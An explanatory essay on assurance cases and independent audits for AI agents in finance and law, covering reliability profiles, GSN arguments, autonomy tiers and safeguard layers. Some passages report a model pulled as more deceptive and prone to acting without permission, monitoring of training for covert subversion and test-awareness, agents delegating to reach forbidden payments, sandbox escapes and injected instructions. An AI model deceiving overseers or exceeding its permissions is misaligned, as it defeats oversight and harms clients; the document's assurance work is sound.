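# Assurance cases and independent audits for autonomous AI agents in finance, law and other high-stakes work

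## Assurance cases, audits and AI agents

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use under stated conditions. Engineers write them for aircraft, railways, cars and medical devices, often because a regulator wants to read one before the system goes into service. An audit is an examination of a system, or of the organisation that runs it, by people who did not build the system. When auditors examine an assurance case, they check whether the evidence exists and supports the claims.

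AI agents, programs that take actions as well as produce text, have brought this practice into offices where it used to be rare. Banks and payment companies now use agents to check payment instructions, draft lending papers and write software, and some lawyers use similar systems to prepare contracts. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but it is much harder to recover a wire transfer after settlement or withdraw a report that a bank has already filed with its regulator.

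### What an agent is made of

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is the firm behind AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, defines an agent as software that pursues a goal somebody else has set and can, with some autonomy, choose, order and carry out actions. An agent works in a loop. A language model receives a task and a list of tools, picks a tool, gets the result, and decides what to do next, until it judges the task finished or something stops it.

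Several parts surround the model. The tools are the other programs it can call, such as a customer database, an email system or a payments platform. The credentials are the keys and roles that determine what it can do in those programs. The harness is the software that runs the model's steps, makes the tool calls, requests human approval and keeps the logs. The environment is the machines, networks and data in which all this runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) adds an accountable owner and a date to these parts and treats the whole configuration as the thing to assess. A deployment is such a configuration in use.

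Their paper is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and its lead author once ran the main US regulator of national banks. They propose that a firm claim reliability only for a stated autonomy, domain, set of actions and set of controls. The case for making such claims about each deployment, rather than the product, seems hard to dispute, because an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. A deployment can also move outside its stated limits without anyone at the firm intending it, because a supplier updates the model or a colleague adds a tool.

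Stripe's *Minions*, an engineering article from the payments company, describes the separate parts of one agent in detail. Minions write code without supervision. Stripe built their harness from goose, an early coding agent by the company Block, and directs each run with what it calls a blueprint, a sequence in which some steps run ordinary code (check the formatting, push the changes) and others let the model work out how to do the task. A central server offers nearly 500 tools, and each minion gets a small subset by default. The environment is a disposable cloud machine with no access to real user data, live services or the open internet.

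Because of that isolation, Stripe lets a minion run with full permissions on its machine and asks nobody to confirm individual steps. If the automated tests fail, the agent gets one more try, and after the second round the work goes to a person. People review the resulting changes, more than 1,300 a week, before they enter the codebase. An assurance case for minions would therefore rely mainly on the isolation and the final review, and only a little on the model behaving well. Most of that argument would no longer hold if the same agent had credentials for live payment systems. This account also comes from Stripe itself, which reports no outside check of the isolation.

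Hsu and colleagues sort controls like these into safeguard layers: the model, the tools, the harness, the environment, the links between agents, and any shared platform. They do this because controls in different places catch different failures and none is enough alone. Layers add less protection when they share a weakness. For example, a new tool on Stripe's central server becomes available to hundreds of agents at once, so a flaw in that tool would reach them too.

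### Agents at work in banks and law firms

Staff at BNY, a bank that holds or administers more than $57 trillion in assets for clients, build agents on an internal platform called Eliza. According to a customer story by OpenAI (2025), which supplies some of the models, BNY's more advanced agents are "digital employees" with their own identities, access controls and workflows. Their work includes validating payment instructions and improving the security of code. One group of specialists reviews how each proposed use handles data, another reviews the proposal again before release, and a senior council considers novel or high-impact cases. The story is limited evidence because it is a supplier's marketing, gives no error rates and doesn't specify whether a person checks each payment instruction after the agent does.

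DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia by assets, uses agents to prepare the credit memos it relies on when lending to large companies. Computer Weekly describes a chain of roughly 70 to 80 agents that gathers annual reports, financial statements, news and the bank's own notes on the client. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that the memo is a starting point, which bankers then question and refine. DBS wants to cut the time its bankers spend on this work by at least 30 percent. A long chain is hard to assure. If an early agent misreads a debt figure, the memo will be wrong even if every later agent does its job properly, so testing each agent separately would not show whether the memo is sound.

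Clear examples of agents in law firms are harder to find. Realtid's *Toppjurister lämnar storbyråerna för AI-byråer*, a Swedish news report, covers Omnilex, a Zurich company that began as a legal research tool and now operates as an AI-driven law firm. Its new head in the United States, a former Goodwin partner, says the AI prepares the work and a lawyer reviews and signs it. Its first American matters are start-up governance, venture financings and commercial contracts. Realtid does not call the software an agent, and it may be something simpler. *Where agentic AI is gaining ground in legal practice* (Robbie, 2026) reports from a panel discussion that legal professionals have begun to adopt agent-based systems while keeping strict rules on human oversight.

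Among the examples of legal work, BNY's has the firmest numbers. OpenAI reports that BNY's contract review assistant cuts review time by 75% across more than 3,000 supplier agreements a year. The customer story includes no data on whether the remaining time is enough for a lawyer to notice a clause that the assistant missed. The same doubt applies wherever software prepares a document and a person signs it, since the signature is a safeguard only if the person actually reads the document.

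### The parts of an assurance case

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) set out the standard vocabulary in *LLMs as Judges*. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence consists of concrete facts, such as test results, specifications, simulations and formal reviews. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It usually has several levels, with smaller claims supporting larger ones up to a single claim at the top. Assumptions and defeaters matter as much in practice. An assumption is something the argument takes as true without proof. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning that connects them.

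Authors can write all this as prose, but readers tend to get lost in the cross-references of a long prose argument. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used graphical alternative, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that breaks a claim into smaller ones. A circle holds an item of evidence, called a solution.

Hsu and colleagues imagine an agent that sorts out failed or doubtful payments at a bank. It may read records, draft messages and write internal notes, and the bank forbids it to move money. A small GSN diagram for that prohibition might have four nodes:

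- Goal G1: the agent cannot move funds.
- Strategy S1: argue from the agent's credential, which is its only way into the payment systems.
- Goal G2: the payments platform refuses every transfer request that carries this credential.
- Solution Sn1: the log of a test in which the agent attempted transfers of each type and the platform refused them all.

Arrows with solid heads run downward from G1 to Sn1, and each means "supported by". A hollow-headed arrow would link S1 to its assumption that the agent holds no other credential. A small hollow diamond under G2 would mean that its support had not yet been worked out.

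GSN diagrams can also show objections. A rebuttal is a counter-argument with its own support, such as a bank statement showing a transfer the agent made. An undercutting defeater adds facts that weaken the reasoning. For example, an engineer might find that the agent can ask a second agent that has payment rights to act for it. The test log is still accurate and G2 may still be true, but together they no longer establish G1. Much of the benefit of drawing the argument is that reviewers can see which part is weak. A reviewer with only the test log would probably have asked for more tests, even though the weak point was the assumption about credentials.

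Real cases have far more than four nodes. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control system whose safety case may run past 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers do, and in a document that long they can end up checking the presentation instead of the argument. Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers and found them helpful, though they were sometimes generic or made things up. They concluded that people still have to refine what the models produce.

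### Where safety cases came from

The theory of argument behind these diagrams draws heavily on the work of the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he objected that formal logic poorly describes how people justify claims in practice, and he took legal reasoning as his model. In his account, a person supports a claim with data, relies on a warrant to justify the step from data to claim, and must account for rebuttals, which are circumstances in which that step fails. The evidence, strategies and defeaters in these diagrams closely resemble data, warrants and rebuttals, respectively.

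Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil and gas platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations of 1992 required it. Safety cases were already used elsewhere, and Yu and colleagues put their use in safety-critical fields at more than fifty years.

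The change moved the burden of proof to the operator, which had to explain why its platform was safe enough instead of waiting for an inspector to find a broken rule. This approach suits AI agents fairly well, because nobody yet has a settled list of rules that would make one safe. But it also means that the party that most wants the system approved writes the case for it, which is why defeaters and readers from outside the project matter so much.

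### Testing, validation, audit, certification and monitoring

People use these terms loosely, and a supplier's brochure may use several of them for the same piece of work. They differ in who does the checking, what that person examines, and what it produces.

| Activity | Who does it | Object | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developer, deploying firm or hired tester | A model, product or deployment, run on chosen tasks | Results: what the agent did and how often |
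| Validation | People in the firm who did not build the agent | One deployment and its stated use | A judgement of fitness, with limits and conditions |
| Audit | Internal auditors or an outside firm | Governance, controls and the records they leave | A report with findings |
| Certification | An accredited outside body | Usually the firm's management system | A certificate |
| Continuous monitoring | The team that operates the agent | Live actions, as they happen | Logs, alerts and triggers for retesting |

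Writers use "validation" in different senses. Hsu and colleagues call an agent "validated" when the firm has run the tests on it, and "verified" when a qualified independent assessor has run the same tests. In their scheme, the supervisor's role is to examine. AIUC uses "validation" only for a challenge by a function separate from development and operation, which is the sense used in the table.

Certification is the easiest to misunderstand. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, lets accredited bodies certify that an organisation has a well-structured management system. Hsu and colleagues point out that the certificate does not cover how any particular agent behaves. A bank could hold one in good faith while its payments agent had a credential it should never have been given. In the diagram above, the certificate might support a claim about how the bank is run, but it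 could not replace Sn1.

Testing, validation and audit all describe a deployment at a point in time. Monitoring continues afterwards, and may be most useful for showing when earlier evidence no longer applies. When the supplier of the imagined payments agent ships a new model version, the bank suspends its reliability claim until somebody has repeated the tests.

### The three lines of defence

Financial firms divide the work of checking themselves among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit that owns the activity and its risk. The second is the risk function, which sets limits and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

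AIUC applies the scheme to agents. With an agent that issues refunds, the worry is that it pays an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The business unit that wants the agent describes its use, its limits and the harm it could do. It also installs the controls (approved tools only, a cap on each refund, a record of every call) and shows test results. The risk function asks whether the cap is sensible, whether the tests included attempts to get round it, and under what conditions the agent may go live. Internal audit later checks whether the controls were well designed and worked.

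An outside assessor is separate from all three lines. AIUC recommends that firms consider one when they lack the competence or independence to judge an agent themselves, when an outsider can obtain evidence that they cannot, or when the agent has substantial autonomy or affects critical operations. AIUC has an interest in this advice, since more outside assessment would probably mean more use of its own standard, but the advice is still reasonable for a small bank that buys an agent it could not have built. The firm remains responsible for the agent after an outside assessment. In AIUC's refund example, the firm decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

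## Writing the argument for one deployed agent

Before a firm can decide whether to accept an agent's remaining risk, someone has to write down what the tests should establish. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document for this, the Agent Reliability Profile, which links a limited claim about one deployment to the evidence for it. Their September 2026 draft contains only illustrative examples and no results from real use, and they describe compiling Profiles for real deployments as the next step. But the draft specifies field by field what a claim about a financial agent should contain, so readers can already check where such a claim would be weak.

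### The scope of the claim

A Profile covers one deployment, so a supplier's test results can go into the file but cannot replace a claim about the configured agent. If the agent can pass work to a second agent, the Profile must also cover what the second agent may do on its behalf.

For a deployment D, they write the scope of the claim as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, which depends on how much the agent does without a person. O is the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system should work. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action the firm permits and prohibits, and C is the control envelope, the safeguards around the agent. The firm then claims only that the agent works reliably inside this boundary.

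A critic can prove the claim wrong on any of its parts. The autonomy claim fails if the approval logs show that people accept everything automatically. The domain claim fails if the agent keeps operating after it leaves its domain. The action claim fails if the agent's permissions allow anything outside A⁺, and the control claim fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

Hsu and colleagues define five tiers by what the agent does and by who or what takes over when it cannot continue.

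| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | None needed |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task, with a person approving every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set triggers | The person, after a handoff |
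| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, inside limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

The tier depends on what happens in practice. If a bank's software asks for approval of every action but the staff always click "accept", the agent counts as T3. A higher tier isn't always more dangerous. A T4 agent that blocks suspicious card payments and has a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose supervisor has stopped paying attention. When a firm cannot specify the limits or the fallback, the agent gets status U (unprofiled), and the firm must fix it, suspend it or formally accept a high risk.

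The domain covers the task, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in finance, from chargebacks to margin calls, and expect the list to grow. The agent also has to detect when it has left its domain. For example, a market research agent should refuse an instruction about a margin call.

For actions they propose twelve classes, in rough order of how hard the action is to undo.

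| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Nothing to reverse |
| A2 Analyse | Score or reconcile data | Nothing to reverse |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo or draft filing | Full |
| A4 Recommend | Propose an escalation | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Partial |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
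| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | None |
| A10 File with a regulator | File a suspicious-activity report | None, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | None, and amplifies risk |
| A12 Delegate | Create agents, grant credentials | Amplifies risk |

The order is not strict, since a bank can unblock a card more easily than it can take back a letter. A11 and A12 come last because they can expand what the agent can do next. The scale is also a poor guide to confidentiality. Reading data leaves nothing to reverse, but a leak of customer records may be impossible to repair, so Hsu and colleagues record the sensitivity of the data separately. They leave theft through security flaws out of scope. Groups of agents need particular care. One agent might retrieve account data, another build a transaction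 and a third submit it, so that together they move funds even though none of them could do so alone.

The draft catalogues 55 controls for the control envelope, grouped by safeguard layer. The Profile records which controls the firm chose and whether they work.

### Floors, provenance and expiry

The issued Profile, P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}, combines the scope S(D) with the evidence (E), the floors (F), the conditions under which the claim stays valid (V), and the identifying details and signatures (I).

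A floor is a pass-or-fail condition, and a firm that fails one cannot issue the Profile, however well the agent did on average. This seems right, because drafting a thousand good payment notes should not make up for the agent then trying to send money. Hsu and colleagues also keep the other measures separate and give no overall score.

Each important entry in the evidence records whether someone measured it, checked it against the live configuration, took it from a signed document or personally attested to it, or whether the evidence is absent. If the bank's policy limits an agent to reading records but the agent's credential also allows writing, the Profile has to show that conflict, which an ordinary policy review might never have found.

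A Profile expires on a date or when something on its invalidation list happens, whichever comes first. The list normally includes:

- a move into a new domain, or a new class of higher-consequence action
- the removal of a critical control
- new access or a new route for delegating work
- a change to the model or harness that could alter the behaviour the firm tested

Both examples in the draft last one month. Hsu and colleagues also suggest a stricter version, in which every Profile expires after a set number of days unless someone renews it using fresh information.

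### Three levels and the lowest one

A Profile can rest on any of three levels of evidence. At Level 1, "asserted", software compiles the Profile from the firm's documents and settings, and a named owner signs it without anyone running the agent. Level 2, "validated", requires tests by the firm itself, and Level 3, "verified", requires tests by an independent assessor.

A firm can reach different levels on different axes, but the headline level is the lowest of the four:

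L_headline = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose a bank pays an assessor to check the agent's actions and controls, tests the domain itself, and has only a written policy to show that staff review the agent's work. The levels are (1, 2, 3, 3), and the headline is the lowest of these, Level 1. Without this rule, a supplier could advertise the independent check of the controls and leave out the weak evidence for staff review.

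The levels rank evidence by who produced it and how, not by how much of it there is, so one Level 2 Profile might rest on 50 runs and another on 5,000. Hsu and colleagues report comparability separately, with a flag for agents that an independent assessor has run through a shared reference environment with hidden scenarios. The flag doesn't raise the level, because good results in the reference environment may not carry over to the bank's own.

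### An agent that sorts financial-crime alerts

Banks use software to flag suspicious transactions, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate further. Hsu and colleagues imagine an agent that works through these alerts for retail customers. It covers structuring (splitting cash deposits to avoid a reporting threshold) and the rapid movement of funds through an account. The claim is that the agent is reliable at T2 for reading, analysing, drafting and recommending, provided that an analyst approves every outcome, the agent has read-only access to customer data, and the system keeps a record of the agent's work.

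The draft supplies this scope, the prohibitions and the floors. The table turns them into an argument, with illustrative evidence and defeaters.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot close a case, file a report or contact a customer | A map of its permissions and a log of refused attempts | It can edit a field that makes other software close the case |
| An analyst decides every alert | Approval times, edits and rejections | Analysts accept almost everything within seconds |
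| Its narratives contain no invented facts | Checkers compare each statement with the case record | The checker is a language model with the same blind spots as the agent |
| It stops at alerts outside its domain | Testers plant sanctions and trade-laundering cases among the alerts | The planted cases are much more obvious than real ones |
| The tested agent is the one in service | Matching records of model, tools and settings | The supplier changed the model behind an unchanged version name |

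The defeater in the first row would be easy to miss. Every direct attempt to close a case fails, so the test log shows no problem, and the engineer who wrote the test may not know that another program closes any case marked "duplicate". More direct attempts would not answer the defeater, but the bank could remove the agent's access to the field for marking duplicates or test the whole path to closure.

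The hard floor in this example applies to invented facts, and how much a pass shows depends heavily on the number of tests. If checkers examine 300 narratives and find none with an invented fact, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. (The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of trials.) A bank with 5,000 alerts a month could have around 50 narratives a month with an invented fact, even though the agent had passed the floor. Hsu and colleagues leave the necessary number of repetitions as an open research question.

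The floors also don't cover recommendations to dismiss alerts about real money laundering, which are probably the most damaging ordinary mistake. They cover forbidden actions, invented facts, domain boundaries and data handling. The proposed tests would also measure correctness, but the example sets no pass-or-fail limit on missed cases. A bank using this template should probably add one.

### An agent that prepares a court filing

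In this constructed example, an American law firm uses an agent to research and draft motions to dismiss, which ask a court to throw out a claim. The firm claims that the agent is reliable at T2 for such motions in one federal district. The claim covers reading, analysing, drafting and saving drafts. A lawyer must approve the brief, and software must check the citations. The firm prohibits the agent from filing anything, writing to the client or opening another client's documents.

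Hsu and colleagues think their framework could work outside finance if experts in each field redefine the domains. The action classes would also need some work. The closest match for a court filing is A10, which they wrote for regulators.

The firm's easiest sub-claim to support is that the agent cannot file documents with the court. The agent has no credential for the court's electronic filing system, and the firm has a log of its failed attempts to file during a test. But if the agent works in a browser where the lawyer is already logged in, it can use the lawyer's login to file. The firm can answer that objection by giving the agent a separate browser and repeating the test.

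The firm also claims that every case in the brief exists. Ordinary code looks up each citation in a legal database and holds back the brief if one is missing, so this check does not depend on the model. A harder problem is that a real case may not support the sentence that cites it. If lawyers compared 300 such sentences with the judgments and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be 1%. The client and the court care about the whole brief, and at that rate a brief with 40 citations would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one bad one, if errors fall independently.

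Omissions are harder still to check for. American lawyers must generally tell the court about binding authority directly against their client if the other side hasn't mentioned it. To test whether the agent finds such authority, the firm might run it on old motions and check whether it finds the cases the judge relied on. The defeater is that the model may have seen those judgments in training, so it could do well on old motions and badly on new ones. The firm would need to test it on motions decided after the model's training ended.

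Finally, the firm relies on the lawyer. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. This makes the lawyer accountable, but even a log showing many edits would be poor evidence that the citations are correct, because a lawyer can spend an hour improving the prose without opening any of the cited cases.

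### How sure should anyone be?

A reader of either example would learn what the firm claims and who checked those claims, but not how strongly to believe them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly to address this problem, in a 2020 manifesto and later papers.

They restrict an argument to five kinds of step. The author can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim with an equivalent one, split it into parts, calculate it from other values, or connect it to evidence. Each step needs a side-claim that explains why it is valid. In the court example, the firm replaces "the agent finds binding cases in new motions" with "the agent found them in old motions". The side-claim is that the old motions resemble the new ones and that the model had not already seen the answers. Writing the side-claim down lets a reviewer see which assumptions to challenge.

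Bloomfield and Rushby want these steps to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims and the side-claim are true, the claim above them must be true. Any doubt about that claim can then be traced to specific statements. They also separate what a test measured from what the result is useful for. For example, "The agent found the binding case in 95 of 100 old motions" is a measurement, and whether it is evidence about next month's work is a separate question.

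Reviewers judge how much confidence a case deserves in three ways. They check that the argument is sound and the evidence strong, look for defeaters and record how each was resolved, and assess the doubts that remain. The aim is a case that no credible new information would overturn. That standard is hard to meet when the supplier changes the software every few months.

One measure of weight they discuss comes from the statistician I. J. Good. It is the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. To apply it to the score of 95 out of 100 with invented probabilities, suppose a good agent would score that well 90% of the time. If the model has seen the judgments, a bad agent might also do so 80% of the time, so the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the score is almost no evidence that the agent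 is good. If the judgments are new, a bad agent might score that well only 5% of the time, and the ratio is 18, which makes the same score strong evidence. Neither "Level 2" nor "Level 3" captures this difference.

The Profile also doesn't account for how doubts add up. If a claim follows from four sub-claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 20%. That upper limit holds whether or not the doubts share a cause. The Profile's minimum rule stops good evidence on one axis from hiding weak evidence on another, but it gives four equally weak axes the same headline as one weak axis and three strong ones.

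Numbers like these can look more exact than they are. In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that the techniques could give implausible results. They found little evidence that working engineers could trust any of them. It therefore seems better to use the calculations to find weak points in the argument than to report a final probability.

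### Wider arguments and arguments about training

The BIG argument, by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues (2025), covers more than the Profile. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case addresses privacy, fairness and other ethical questions as well as safety. An integrated case connects the technical argument about the model to an argument about the whole system and the people it affects. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes considering context and matching effort to risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also emphasizes context in its definition of a safety case.

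For the alert agent, this would extend the argument to the bank's customers. The agent might stay inside every limit in its Profile and still recommend closer scrutiny of people from one community far more often than the facts justify. Hsu and colleagues deliberately leave fairness, explainability and consumer compliance to other frameworks. The BIG argument would require the bank to discuss who benefits, who bears the risk and whether the trade-off is acceptable. The bank would express its confidence through reasons that reviewers can challenge, with no equivalent of a headline level. That makes it harder to compare two agents, but some of these questions can't sensibly be scored.

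OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, concerns an earlier stage, the training of its most capable models. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise put the duty to explain on frontier developers and left out the firms that build products on their models. A bank could therefore use such a case as evidence about the model it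 buys, but would still have to make the safety argument for its own agent.

The technical part covers the model's behavioural training, containment and monitoring. Developers would keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, and monitors could pause a run automatically. Developers would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and would block further progress if the results crossed set thresholds.

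The operational part may be more useful to a bank or law firm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi lists written dissents, "pre-mortems" in which people imagine how the run might go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Confidence is expressed as several named people's agreement to proceed, with the objections on file. He thinks the full list would be a large improvement but still not a sufficient safety case for very advanced systems. He would also count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. The alert agent's floors already count blocked attempts, which show what the agent would have done if the block had failed.

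OpenAI has since gone further, by its own account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves on to internal use or public release. It also signed up four outside assessors that month. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

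1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

An assurance case needs sub-claims like these, and they depend on one another. A clean record of internal use supports the third claim only if the fourth is true, because an undetectable attempt would leave the same clean record.

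### Paperwork, confirmation and age

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the accident, and that careful work could have caught them. Nimrods had flown for more than thirty years, so people assumed they were safe anyway and treated the safety case as a formality. BAE Systems, which prepared it, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without doing its job properly. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter "risk cases" that the people responsible for an aircraft would write and understand themselves.

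The Profile partly follows this advice. It is short, shows where the evidence for each entry came from, and lists open findings in the document itself. Software can also find a missing control faster than a reader can. This matters because reviewers of large cases have to dig through documents to find the argument, which Yu and colleagues call "industrial archaeology". But making documents easier to produce can make the problem worse. BNY reports that 20,000 employees build agents on its platform, and a bank of that size could generate thousands of Level 1 Profiles that nobody reads. The Nimrod case also listed its open hazards, and people still signed it. Hsu and colleagues sensibly propose to stop if Profiles turn out to be expensive or useless for decisions, but a risk committee could also find them convenient without learning anything from them.

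Confirmation bias is harder to fix with a better form. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that safety engineers should try to show the opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby's search for defeaters and OpenAI's written dissents are both ways to address this objection. Yu and colleagues describe the standard review method for GSN diagrams, which also ends with an attempt to defeat the argument. Still, the people closest to a project usually choose which doubts to write down, and nobody can prove that the list is complete. thezvi has the same worry about OpenAI's list of risks.

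Even Level 3 helps less here than its name suggests. The independent assessor runs the same tests as the firm under the same conditions, which should catch a firm that misreports its results. But if the test scenarios overlook the "duplicate" field in the alert system, both will miss the defeater. A better response would be to pay the assessor to look for other defeaters itself, and to publish how many it finds.

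Assurance also goes out of date quickly. Yu and colleagues report that writing and maintaining a large case by hand can take several months, while the Profiles in the draft last only one month. New models are not reliably better. thezvi reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, and that its head of safety systems said the newer model was more deceptive and more likely to push ahead without permission. A law firm that had assumed an upgrade could only help would have been wrong about the behaviour its claim covered.

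Invalidation lists work well for changes that a firm can see. They work less well for deciding whether a model update "can alter tested behaviour", because the firm may have to retest the agent to find out. Dividing the argument well reduces the retesting. After a model update, the law firm can keep its evidence that the agent has no credential for the filing system, since the credential has not changed. It must repeat the tests of whether the agent finds binding cases and represents them correctly, which are slower because lawyers have to read the judgments.

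Hsu and colleagues say it is still an open question which changes need a full evaluation and which need only a partial one. They plan to check first whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. Firms would then run the tests on their own agents and see whether the results surprise them, for instance by revealing controls that exist in the documents but not in the software. The draft also leaves open which measures in a Profile best predict real incidents.

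## Which layers can be audited separately

To limit retesting after a model update, a firm has to know which parts of a deployment auditors can examine separately and which faults appear only when the parts run together.

In this work, "layer" can mean a safeguard layer or a level of examination. A safeguard layer is a group of controls inside one deployment, such as the limits on the agent's tools. A level of examination is the subject of an assessment, such as the model or the bank that runs the agent. An auditor could examine a supplier, its model and a bank's risk committee and write three clean reports without testing the agent's payment credential.

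### Levels of examination

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a governance audit of the company that designs and distributes the model, a model audit between initial training and release, and an application audit of each product that uses the model. Mökander and colleagues believed this was the first blueprint for auditing large language models at several levels. Earlier auditors had examined single applications, such as software for recruitment or medical diagnosis. That was no longer enough once one company trained a model and many others adapted it to uses the first company could not foresee.

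Mökander and colleagues stress that auditors of different layers have to share their findings with each other. For example, if the model auditor finds that a model often invents case citations, the auditor of a legal research product that uses it should test for that. But they leave open who should do the audits and how to make firms act on the results. This is a serious gap for a bank, because the model's supplier, the product's developer and the bank are often three companies, and they may have no duty to share what they find.

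They also wrote before agents with their own credentials were common, and their governance audit covers the model's provider, not the bank that deploys it. Hsu and colleagues separate five levels and illustrate them with the imagined payments agent.

| Level | Question | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Does the model or agent do defined tasks well? | The supplier shows that it reconciles records reliably |
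| Institution | Does the firm manage AI risk soundly? | The bank rules out moving funds without a person |
| Deployment | What may this configured agent do, and how good is the evidence? | The bank tests it for reading, analysing, drafting and internal notes |
| Identity | Which agent is this, and on whose authority does it act? | Its credential points to the deployment the bank tested |
| Single action | Should this action go ahead now? | The control software blocks a transfer and logs the attempt |

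Different people can check most of the layers at different times. A supplier evaluates its product before release, auditors review the institution periodically, and software decides on individual actions in real time, as in Singapore's framework for agentic finance. None of these checks can replace another. A valid credential shows that the right agent is calling, but that agent can still misread a payment record. The connections between layers also need checking. If the bank adds a tool and the credential still points to last month's deployment, the payments platform will accept an agent that nobody has tested.

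### What someone can check without running the agent

The safeguard layers all belong to the deployment level. Hsu and colleagues list nine controls in the model, ten in the tools, eleven in the harness, nine in the environment, eight between agents and eight in a shared platform. They want firms to test the layers together, but the layers can still be checked separately first. The controls in the table come from their catalogue, while the split between evidence from separate layers and evidence from the whole system is an inference from how those controls work.

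| Safeguard layer | What someone can check alone | Who could do it | Evidence | What only a whole-system test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Refusals, warnings before irreversible steps | Supplier or outside evaluator | Repeated runs on fixed prompts | Whether the behaviour survives the bank's instructions, tools and long tasks |
| Tools | Credentials, permitted actions, transaction caps | Security engineers, IT auditors | Permission maps, scripted requests that should fail | Whether permitted calls add up to a forbidden result |
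| Harness | Approval gates, logging, budgets, kill switch | Internal audit | Settings, logs, shutdown drills | Whether approvers notice errors in the agent's real work |
| Environment | Sandbox, network limits, rollback | Penetration testers | Attempted escapes, restored data | Whether documents the agent has to read can redirect it |
| Between agents | Delegation rights, message signing, separate credentials | Security engineers | Map of connections, forged messages | Composite actions and errors that spread |
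| Shared platform | Tool registry, autonomy ceiling, version records | Assessor independent of the platform team | Session records, attempts to exceed the ceiling | Whether the ceiling holds for unusual combinations of tools and agents |

The tool layer is the easiest to audit separately. To check a $10,000 cap on each transfer, an engineer can use the agent's credential to request a $10,001 transfer from the payments platform, without running the model. If the platform enforces the cap for every caller, the test result still applies after the model is updated. A cap on each transfer does not limit the total, so an agent could still send $50,000 in five transfers of $10,000. To prevent this, the engineer can add a daily limit and test it the same way.

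A penetration tester can similarly take the model's place inside the sandbox and try to escape. This evidence is weaker because it depends on the tester being at least as good at escaping as the model.

The model layer is much harder to audit separately. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that assessments of trustworthiness have to cover the whole system, because a small early error can grow over many steps and attackers can hide instructions in the documents an agent retrieves.

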